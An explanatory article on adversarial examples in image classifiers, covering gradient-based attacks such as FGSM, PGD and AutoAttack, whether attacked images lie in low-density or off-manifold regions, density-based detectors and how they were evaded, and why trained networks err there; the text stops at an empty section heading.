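# Adversarial examples, low-density regions and denoising as a defence

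## What is an adversarial example, and what does denoising mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) mislabels it, though a person would still give it the original label. Most research on the effect concerns image recognition with neural networks, and the standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy of Google. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the pixel values up or down by a tiny fixed amount, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern doesn't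 resemble a gibbon either. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.

One possible explanation is that the altered panda lies in a part of the space of possible images where the network had almost no training examples, so training never determined the network's answer there. If so, a denoiser might help. A denoiser is a model that learns to recover a clean input from one with random noise added, and the noise moves its training inputs into parts of the space with few examples. The open questions are whether the lack of examples causes the error and whether a denoiser can make up for it.

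### From gradients to attacks

An image classifier takes an image x and computes a score $z_k$ for every class k. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and these are the "confidences" in the panda example. A loss function then measures how bad the output is when the correct label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

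$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is close to zero when nearly all the confidence falls on the correct class, and it grows without limit as that confidence shrinks.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient contains one number for each pixel value, and the number's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* stresses that the two calculations are equally easy, so any network that can be trained with gradients can also be attacked with them.

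The panda attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and his co-authors named it the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Over a short distance, a change δ alters the loss by roughly $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope for pixel value i. If no single value may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of $g_i$. The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, the combined effect of thousands of shifts that are each too small to see.

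Random noise of the same size does not have this effect, because its pushes cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on such noise would prepare a network for the attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network mislabelled 89.4% of attacked images, and one trained with a random shift of plus or minus ε at each pixel still mislabelled 86.2%. This is a reason to doubt that random noise can provide robustness, although a denoiser learns a different task from its noise than this classifier did.

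One step has an obvious weakness: the slopes at x need not hold a little further on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore made projected gradient descent (PGD) their standard attack. It repeats a smaller step of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

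Here Π is the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. Under a per-pixel limit, this means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the permitted range.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tried both attacks on a network they had trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. The network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has proved less reliable as a rule for testing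 defences, for reasons given below.

### How large a change counts

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal definition. Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c. An image z is adversarial for x if it is a valid image, is at most ε away from x, and gets its highest score for a class other than c. Human judgement enters this definition only through ε, the perturbation budget, which researchers set low enough that the true label should stay the same. Mądry and colleagues mention that a budget above 0.5 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is too high because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could be expected to classify them correctly.

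Two ways of measuring the change δ = z − x dominate the field:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L-infinity constraint limits how much an attacker can change each pixel value, but not how many values they can change. With an L2 constraint, the attacker can distribute the change across the pixel values however they like, as long as its total Euclidean length stays within the limit.

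A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If an attacker shifts each value by the full per-pixel limit of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole change has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. That is about three and a half times the usual L2 limit for such images, which is 0.5. But an attacker under the L2 limit can shift a single value by 0.5, half its range, which the per-pixel limit forbids. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and a defence that holds under one may well fail under the other.

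These lengths are small compared with the distances between photographs. Shifting every value by 4/255 in a colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common size for larger photographs, gives an L2 length of about 6.1. The typical distance between two such photographs in the ImageNet collection is about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. By this measure, the attacked image remains very close to the original and very far from any photograph of another class.

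### The usual yardsticks

Most of the experiments use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". ImageNet has larger photographs and, in its standard form, a thousand classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the budgets for its public leaderboard at 8/255 (L-infinity) and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 (L-infinity) for ImageNet. The values come from earlier literature, and other researchers mostly use them too.

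Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it would label correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this for a realistic network (the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer), so experimenters run an attack and count the images that are still labelled correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those images.

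Croce and Hein showed that PGD can easily miss adversarial examples. When the confidence $p_y$ in the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant causes this without changing any of the model's answers. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, they found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same PGD attack far more effective. This is an instance of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

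Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tests up to 5,000 altered images on the classifier. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 classifiers, the drop exceeded 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it has since become the common choice.

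RobustBench also uses AutoAttack, but it does not accept every defence. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks can fail on these even when the defence is weak. This rules out defences that add fresh random noise to each image before denoising it, so the field's most trusted benchmark leaves out many denoising defences. Claims about those defences rest on attacks that researchers had to design case by case.

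Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was more accurate when the attacker had no direct access to it. It correctly labelled 50.0% of images after seven steps of PGD against the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker computed the same attack on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had been trained only on ordinary images. NIST counts knowledge of any protective measures as part of white-box knowledge, and an attack that uses that knowledge is an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the classifier but doesn't know that a denoiser processes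 its inputs first is much weaker.

### Density, manifold and noise

Every possible CIFAR-10 image can be represented as a point in a space with 3,072 axes, one for each colour value. The density p(x) is the probability, per unit of volume, that a photograph drawn from the data falls near the point x. Picking all the colour values at random produces static, and nearly the whole space consists of images like that, where the density is close to zero. A low-density region is a part of the space where the data distribution puts very little probability, so training samples are rare or absent.

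A picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog if the light fades a little or the camera moves. Small changes like these trace out a curved sheet with far fewer than 3,072 directions. Natural data are thought to lie near such a sheet, which researchers call the data manifold. A point on it is on-manifold, and any other point is off-manifold. For real photographs this is a working assumption, since nobody has a formula for the sheet. A point can be on the manifold without being in a dense region. For example, a picture of a dog in a pose that hardly anyone photographs lies on the manifold, but in a sparse part of it.

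Noise moves images off the manifold in a controlled way. To add it, one draws an independent random number from a bell curve for every colour value:

$$x_\sigma = x + \sigma n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value in the image. For an image with d values, the total length of the noise is about σ√d, so a noise level of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 gives a length of about 1.74. This is also the length of the largest change an attacker can make under the usual limit of 8/255 per value, but the attacker chooses the direction of the change, while the noise has a random direction.

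A diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, is a denoiser trained at many noise levels and applied in steps. The forward process gradually adds noise to an image, with σ rising until no trace of the original remains. (Many versions also shrink the image as the noise grows, which keeps the overall range of values steady.) The reverse process uses the trained denoiser to remove the noise step by step. Started from pure noise, it produces a new image, and the hope is that this image will not be adversarial. In purification, the reverse process starts from an attacked image instead, in the hope of removing the attack before the image reaches a classifier.

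### An early guess about rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues reported the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). In the same paper, they wrote of "blind spots" and suggested that adversarial inputs form pockets of extremely low probability, where data are scarce. Random sampling would then hardly ever hit a pocket, which would explain why test sets do not reveal them. Yet the pockets would be so finely scattered that almost every test image has one close by.

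Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a toy classifier. The classifier should tell positive numbers from negative ones, but it gives the wrong answer for every rational number. If a number is drawn at random from a continuous range, the classifier is right with probability one, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it that the classifier gets wrong. The same paper objects that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had only pointed to the strong non-linearity of deep networks, an explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues rejected a year later.

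The simplest version of the guess does not easily explain another finding from 2013. Inputs that fooled one network often fooled others that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images. If the blind spots were accidental, different networks should not share them. They might share them if their training data left the same regions empty, and Szegedy and colleagues did suspect some non-obvious link between the blind spots and the data distribution.

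A later article, KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, lists the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets as a myth, because networks mislabel most arbitrary points in space. This objection seems weaker than it looks, because an arbitrary point in image space is random noise with no correct label, whereas an adversarial example is very close to a real photograph and has a label that any person can supply.

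## Do adversarial examples lie where training data are sparse?

Testing whether adversarial examples lie in rare pockets requires a definition of "rare", and researchers have used at least three. An adversarial image might have a low density under the true distribution, the one that real photographs come from. It might lie a measurable distance off the data manifold. Or it might get a low likelihood from a density model, which is fitted to many images and estimates the density at any new one.

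These properties don't always occur together. An image can be on the manifold and still have a low true density, like the dog in the rare pose. If photographs lay exactly on a thin sheet, every point off the sheet would have a true density of zero, including a photograph with a single speck of dust on it, so zero density would be of little help in predicting whether a classifier errs there. Density models can also be wrong, but the early measurements relied on them because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

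### Scoring attacked images with a density model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that attacked images fall mainly in low-density regions, where a classifier has had too few training examples. They suggested this might explain why one attack often fools several networks.

To test this, they trained a PixelCNN, a density model that predicts each colour value of an image from the values before it, on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Multiplying the predictions gives the likelihood of the whole image:

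$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

They then attacked a classifier that was 92% accurate on test images, using four methods that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier, yet it assigned systematically lower likelihoods to the attacked images. To test a single image, Song and colleagues counted how many of the N training images had a likelihood no higher than that image's. If that count is T, the p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Unaltered test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if the images come from the training distribution. The p-values of attacked images were clearly less even, especially for attacks that made larger changes.

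An experiment by Song and colleagues complicates the link between low density and misclassification. As a control, they shifted each colour value by a random amount of up to 8/255. The PixelCNN gave 9,874 of 10,000 such images a likelihood below a cut-off, compared with only 175 of the unaltered images. So the random changes moved nearly all the images into regions to which the PixelCNN assigns low density, but they lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%.

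Song and colleagues replied that this tolerance of random noise comes from how neural networks happen to generalise, and that the data do not guarantee it. They described a second classifier that copies the first one above the likelihood cut-off and guesses at random below it. By their calculation, it would score about 90.6% on unaltered images and only 11.0% on randomly altered ones. The two classifiers are almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, so those images cannot show which one training will produce. This supports a modest form of the sparse-data explanation, in which the data do not determine a classifier's answers in such regions, and something else determines whether those answers are wrong.

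### Moving an image back to where it is likely

If low likelihood causes the error, raising the likelihood should repair it. Song and colleagues built their defence, PixelDefend, on this idea. It goes through an image one colour value at a time. From the values within 16/255 of the original, it picks the one to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, given the values already chosen. This greedy procedure is an approximation, because finding the most probable image within the limit would take too much computation. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

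The attacks at 8/255 reduced the ordinary classifier to 0% accuracy. PixelDefend raised this to 46%, while accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 92% to 85%. Combining a variant of PixelDefend with a classifier trained on one-step attacks raised accuracy under attack to 70%. However, these attacks targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradients vanished as they passed back through the long chain of PixelCNN predictions, and none of the 100 images produced in about ten hours of computing fooled the system.

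Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner succeeded in attacking the whole system a few months later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Their attack cut accuracy to 9% under the same budget. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust. Song and colleagues had expected few images to fool both the classifier and the generative model, reasoning that the directions that raise an image's likelihood have little to do with those that change its label. The attack showed that they were wrong, and that making an image more likely does not necessarily make its label correct.

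### Density inside the classifier

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured density elsewhere. The last hidden layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, φ(x), from which the network computes its class scores. Images of one class tend to cluster there, so Feinman and colleagues estimated how close a new image comes to the training images of the class that the network has assigned to it:

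$$K(x) = \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\big(-\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(s)\|^2 / h^2\big).$$

Here t is the assigned class, $X_t$ is the set of training images in that class, and h sets how quickly a training image's contribution to K shrinks with distance. An attacked image of a dog that the network classifies as a truck should lie outside the truck cluster and get a low K.

Feinman and colleagues found that most attacked images had a lower density than their own originals. On CIFAR-10, the share ranged from 70.1% for the one-step attack to 98.8% for a multi-step attack that continued well past the first error. On MNIST, it ranged from 90.5% to 98.5%. Attacked images also usually had a lower density than images with equally large random changes (69.6% to 99.1% of the time on CIFAR-10). This answers the objection that random noise would lower density just as much, at least when density is measured inside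 the classifier. Feinman and colleagues then combined density with a measure of the network's uncertainty. The combined detector ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary or noisy one 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% of the time on MNIST, where guessing would give 50%.

The success did not carry over to a better attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used an attack that searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density than its original 80% of the time. The false truck usually lay deeper in the truck cluster than the original dog had lain in the dog cluster. The attack was not designed to evade the detector. Feinman and colleagues had used a version of the same attack that changes few pixels by large amounts, and 92.4% of the resulting images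 had a lower density than their originals. The result therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of attack, although the two teams also used different networks.

On MNIST, the density score caught the attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attacker's loss whenever the score fell below the median for training images. The attack then evaded the detector, but the average L2 change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors and evaded every one.

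Carlini and Wagner also examined an earlier detector that relied on certain rare patterns of pixel values in attacked MNIST digits. They traced these patterns to the border of the image, which is almost always pure black in MNIST and which attacks usually brighten slightly. This is a real departure from the data, but it comes from how the digits were centred, and the same analysis found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. They also applied a general statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. Even with 10,000 images, it did not distinguish attacked CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones. This does not prove that the distributions are equal, and Song and colleagues' PixelCNN had detected a difference for other attacks, but the difference is evidently subtle enough for a reasonable measure to miss.

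### Why a high likelihood does not mean a familiar image

The PixelCNN result also depends on whether density models give low likelihoods to unfamiliar images. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that they often don't. Density models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers. For one family of models, they showed that no choice of parameters would remove the effect. They suspected that the models were capturing low-level pixel statistics rather than the content of the images. Song and colleagues had compared attacked images to house numbers shown to a network trained on MNIST digits, but the SVHN result shows that house numbers can receive higher likelihoods than a model's own training data.

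Part of the explanation is that the densest region of a distribution can hold very little of its probability. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, where every value is zero. The density there is about $e^{1536}$, or $10^{667}$, times higher than at a distance of √3,072 ≈ 55. Yet practically every sample lies close to that distance, on a thin shell of radius σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) explains. The shell has so much more volume than the region around the centre that it holds nearly all the probability despite its lower density. Researchers call such a region the typical set, and in high dimensions it need not include the densest points.

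Image models behave similarly. According to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a model of clothing pictures, though nobody had observed that model generating one. A better test would therefore check whether an image's likelihood is close to the average for the model's own samples, and flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. This also casts doubt on PixelDefend's aim, because always picking the most probable value moves an image towards the densest one nearby, which may be nothing like a typical photograph. Song and colleagues warned that if the limit on changes to the image were too large, their procedure would turn every image into the single most probable one.

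Typicality does not settle the question for photographs either, because the test cannot recognise unfamiliar images whose typical set lies inside the model's. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typicality is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as distributions whose components are independent. One proposed solution is to run the test on a model's simpler internal representation of the images, but this may require a much more accurate model than generating plausible pictures does.

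The PixelCNN measurements show that several attacks lower an image's likelihood compared with its own original, but not that the attacked image is rare under the true distribution. Showing that would require data whose distribution is known.

### Attacks on and off a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made such data by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For a given letter and font, the manifold consists of every image that these transformations can produce. The researchers attacked their classifiers with PGD and then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each attacked image. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold, and the attacked image's distance from the manifold was about equal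 to the length of the perturbation.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but we would expect the same of nearly any change to an image. The transformations allow movement in six directions, while a 28×28 pixel image has 784 dimensions. A random change has on average only 6/784 of its squared length along the manifold, so more than 99% of its length points away from it. Leaving the manifold at a right angle therefore doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless noise, and neither do the PixelCNN's low scores.

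Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They altered the settings that generate an image rather than its pixels, and counted a result only if the true label stayed the same. For real images, whose manifold was unknown, they trained a generative model for each class to approximate it. They found such examples in every dataset they tried. Some involved small, meaningful changes, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. On-manifold examples were noticeably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and some lay slightly off the true manifold because the generative models are imperfect.

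When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. But ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before, unless the network had been adversarially trained. This fits the sparse-data explanation fairly well, since extra samples from the manifold add almost no data to the space around it.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used much more data. Its images are 60×60 drawings of a curve, and the task is to determine whether the curve crosses itself. In the SineNet version, 1,200 numbers determine a sum of 300 sine waves, which determines the curve. Every step from those numbers to the pixels is differentiable, so an attacker can search along the manifold. A program can recompute the true label after each change. Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image classifier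 on 66 million drawings without repeating any.

The classifier labelled 98.75% of new drawings correctly. A PGD attack on the pixels with an L2 length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. When the attack could change only the numbers that define the curve, accuracy was 94.8% at the most damaging of nine attack sizes. Restricting the attack to the manifold in this way removed over 90% of the errors. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the attack sizes are in different units and the search along the manifold may be harder. The remaining errors were mostly on drawings that people also find difficult, such as curves that almost touch.

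Kindermans and Staats also tried thickening the manifold by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to the training images. This raised accuracy after the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. In the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, by contrast, training on noise hardly helped, but that noise was no larger than the attack. Kindermans and Staats used noise with a typical length of 4.8, which is 32 times that of the attack, and a training set about a thousand times as large as the one in the MNIST experiment.

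The noise rarely placed training examples where the attacks are. Nearly all the noisy training images lie in the typical set, about 4.8 away from a clean drawing, whereas the attacked images lie only 0.15 away. The noise must therefore have helped mostly by changing how the classifier generalises from one region to another. PGD still caused far more errors than random noise of the same length, although Kindermans and Staats point out that both kinds of altered image are equally likely under the noisy distribution.

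The benefit also shrank at higher resolution. For 120×120 drawings, they doubled the attack's length to keep the change per pixel the same, and the noise-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 88.52%. They note that a similar defence had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they do not expect it to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the manifold grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

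### Errors where the density is uniform

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) removed differences in density in an experiment in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They drew points uniformly from two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, so the density was the same everywhere on each sphere. The classifier had to predict which sphere a point was on.

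They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then ran PGD from random points, rescaling the result after every step so that it stayed on its sphere. This attack found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The errors were very rare yet close to almost every point, like the pockets Szegedy and colleagues had imagined, but they lay on the data distribution itself, where the data are as dense as anywhere else on the sphere.

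Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness is partly a matter of geometry. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps the errors as far as possible from a typical point is a single cap around one pole. In n dimensions the average distance to that cap is roughly

$$d \approx \Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)/\sqrt{n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the surface reaches almost that far. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives only 0.23. The networks they measured were close to this optimum.

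Training data can be sparse even where no region has a low density. Fifty million points are so few for a 500-dimensional sphere that they leave every region of it almost empty. Gilmer and colleagues showed that the number of samples matters by training a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable axes. With 50 million points, the network learned a perfect boundary. With one million, it still made no errors on random samples, but more than 300 of the 500 axes had the wrong length, and adversarial examples existed. Too few samples can therefore leave errors in the middle of the distribution, and a defence that looks for unlikely inputs would miss them.

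Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to photographs. Gilmer and colleagues found that on MNIST, geometry alone doesn't force errors to be as close to the data as they are in practice. A model could misclassify 1% of the digits and the nearest error could still be 6.59 away from a digit on average, but for an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, that distance was only about 1.3.

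Later proofs do extend the argument to other distributions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews them and gives their common intuition: if a distribution concentrates as the number of dimensions grows, most correctly labelled points end up near the edge of the error region, and smaller and smaller changes per value will push them in. One of the bounds gives the chance that an input is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε as at least

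$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. The bound says nothing once U is large, as it would be for images packed tightly around a thin manifold. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) develops this escape route. In its example of a 100-dimensional sphere, a classifier becomes quite robust when both classes occupy small, concentrated regions. Photographs probably resemble that case more than two evenly covered spheres, so the spheres refute the claim that errors require low density without showing that errors on photographs are inevitable.

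Attackers can also stay near the manifold outside toy datasets. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes an attack that searches along the image manifold a diffusion model has learned, and *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) treats an attack as sampling from the overlap between images that fool a classifier and images that look natural.

The evidence supports only a narrower version of the hypothesis. Many small-norm attacks leave the manifold, and the results from letters and curves make it plausible that this is why they succeed so much more easily than attacks that stay on it. But an input can be misclassified without leaving the manifold, and nobody can reliably recognise an attacked photograph by its density. Random noise also leaves the manifold, usually without changing the label, so a lack of training data alone cannot explain why the classifier fails in the particular directions an attacker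 finds.

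## Why is a trained classifier wrong in those places?

A classifier still gives an answer at points far from any training example. The simplest possible explanation for that answer is the random values its weights had before training.

### Weights that training never changes

Consider a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It computes a score $s(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$ and answers with the sign of the score. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over N examples,

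$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i\, s(x_i)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example i, and ℓ is a function that falls as the score moves further towards the correct side. The gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell'\big(y_i\, s(x_i)\big)\, y_i\, x_{ij}.$$

Every term contains $x_{ij}$, the value of coordinate j in example i. If this value is zero in every training example, the gradient is zero at every step, and $w_j$ keeps its initial value. The same is true of any direction along which the training examples have no component. (A coordinate with the same non-zero value in every example does get a gradient, but its weight only adds a constant to the score. Subtracting the average example from the data turns this case into the previous one.)

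A small example shows how much such weights can change a classifier's score. Each input has 1,001 coordinates. The first is +1 or −1, its sign is the label, and its weight after training is 1. The other 1,000 are zero in all the data and keep their initial weights, which are +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The classifier labels every ordinary input correctly, with a score of +1 or −1. An attacker takes an input with the label +1 and shifts each of the 1,000 coordinates by 0.02 against the sign of its weight. The score falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2, from +1 to −1, and the label flips. If the shifts have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.06. To flip the label by changing only the first coordinate, the attacker would have to move it by more than 1, which is more than fifty times the shift in each of the other coordinates.

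No test on ordinary data would reveal this problem. More training data would not fix it, because every new example would also have zeros in those 1,000 coordinates.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of m neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

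They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace of the d-dimensional input space, which leaves ℓ directions unused, and that training changes the $w_i$ but not the $u_i$. The gradient for each $w_i$ is again a weighted sum of training inputs, so the part of $w_i$ along the unused directions never changes. With the usual random initial weights, of variance 1/d, the slope of the output in the unused directions is very likely to be at least

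$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

at any input in the subspace, where k is the number of hidden neurons that are active for that input. If half the neurons are active and nine tenths of the directions are unused, this comes to about 0.47.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope can change a short distance away. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which gives a single direction that flips the label of any input in the subspace if the change is long enough. The required length is at most

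$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose $u_i$ has the opposite sign to the current output. They estimate that N(x) grows no faster than the square of log d for the training examples with the smallest margin, while the length of a typical input grows as √d. In high dimensions, the change is then small compared with the input.

This second theorem requires far more unused directions than neurons, with ℓ at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, no network with more than eight hidden neurons meets this condition. Melamed and colleagues consider this a limitation of their proof technique. They tested three-layer networks by projecting MNIST digits onto 32 directions, training networks with smaller and smaller initial weights in the first layer, and measuring how far PGD had to move a digit to change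 its label. As expected, smaller initial weights made attacks through the unused directions harder. They also made unrestricted attacks harder, but hardly affected attacks within the 32 directions. In theory, L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) also helps, because it shrinks every weight a little at each training step, including those that get no gradient from the data.

### Do small changes simply add up?

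Each shift in the toy example is harmless by itself, and the label flips only because the score adds them all up. Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, thought this explained the whole effect. If a classifier has n weights of average size a, an attack that moves every coordinate by ε can change the score by εan. The limit ε doesn't depend on n, so the attack grows stronger as the number of dimensions rises. Researchers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks are not linear overall. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a purely linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

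Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score on an unaltered image also grows with n, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to that score. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and, at each size, trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with the widest possible gap. Both SVMs misclassified 99% of the digits after a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

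They also found a linear classifier without adversarial examples. It was an SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class, with random static in the left half and either all black or all white in the right half. The SVM put practically all its weight on the right half, so an attacker could change its output only by visibly turning that half grey.

The second objection is convincing, but whether the first holds depends on the data. Enlarging a digit copies its useful information into the new pixels. In the toy example, the useful information stays in one coordinate, so adding empty coordinates does make the attack stronger, and with 4,000 of them, shifts of 0.005 would be enough. Networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Linearity explains how small shifts combine into a large one, but not why a trained classifier has any weight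 in directions that carry no information about the label.

### Boundaries that lean towards the data

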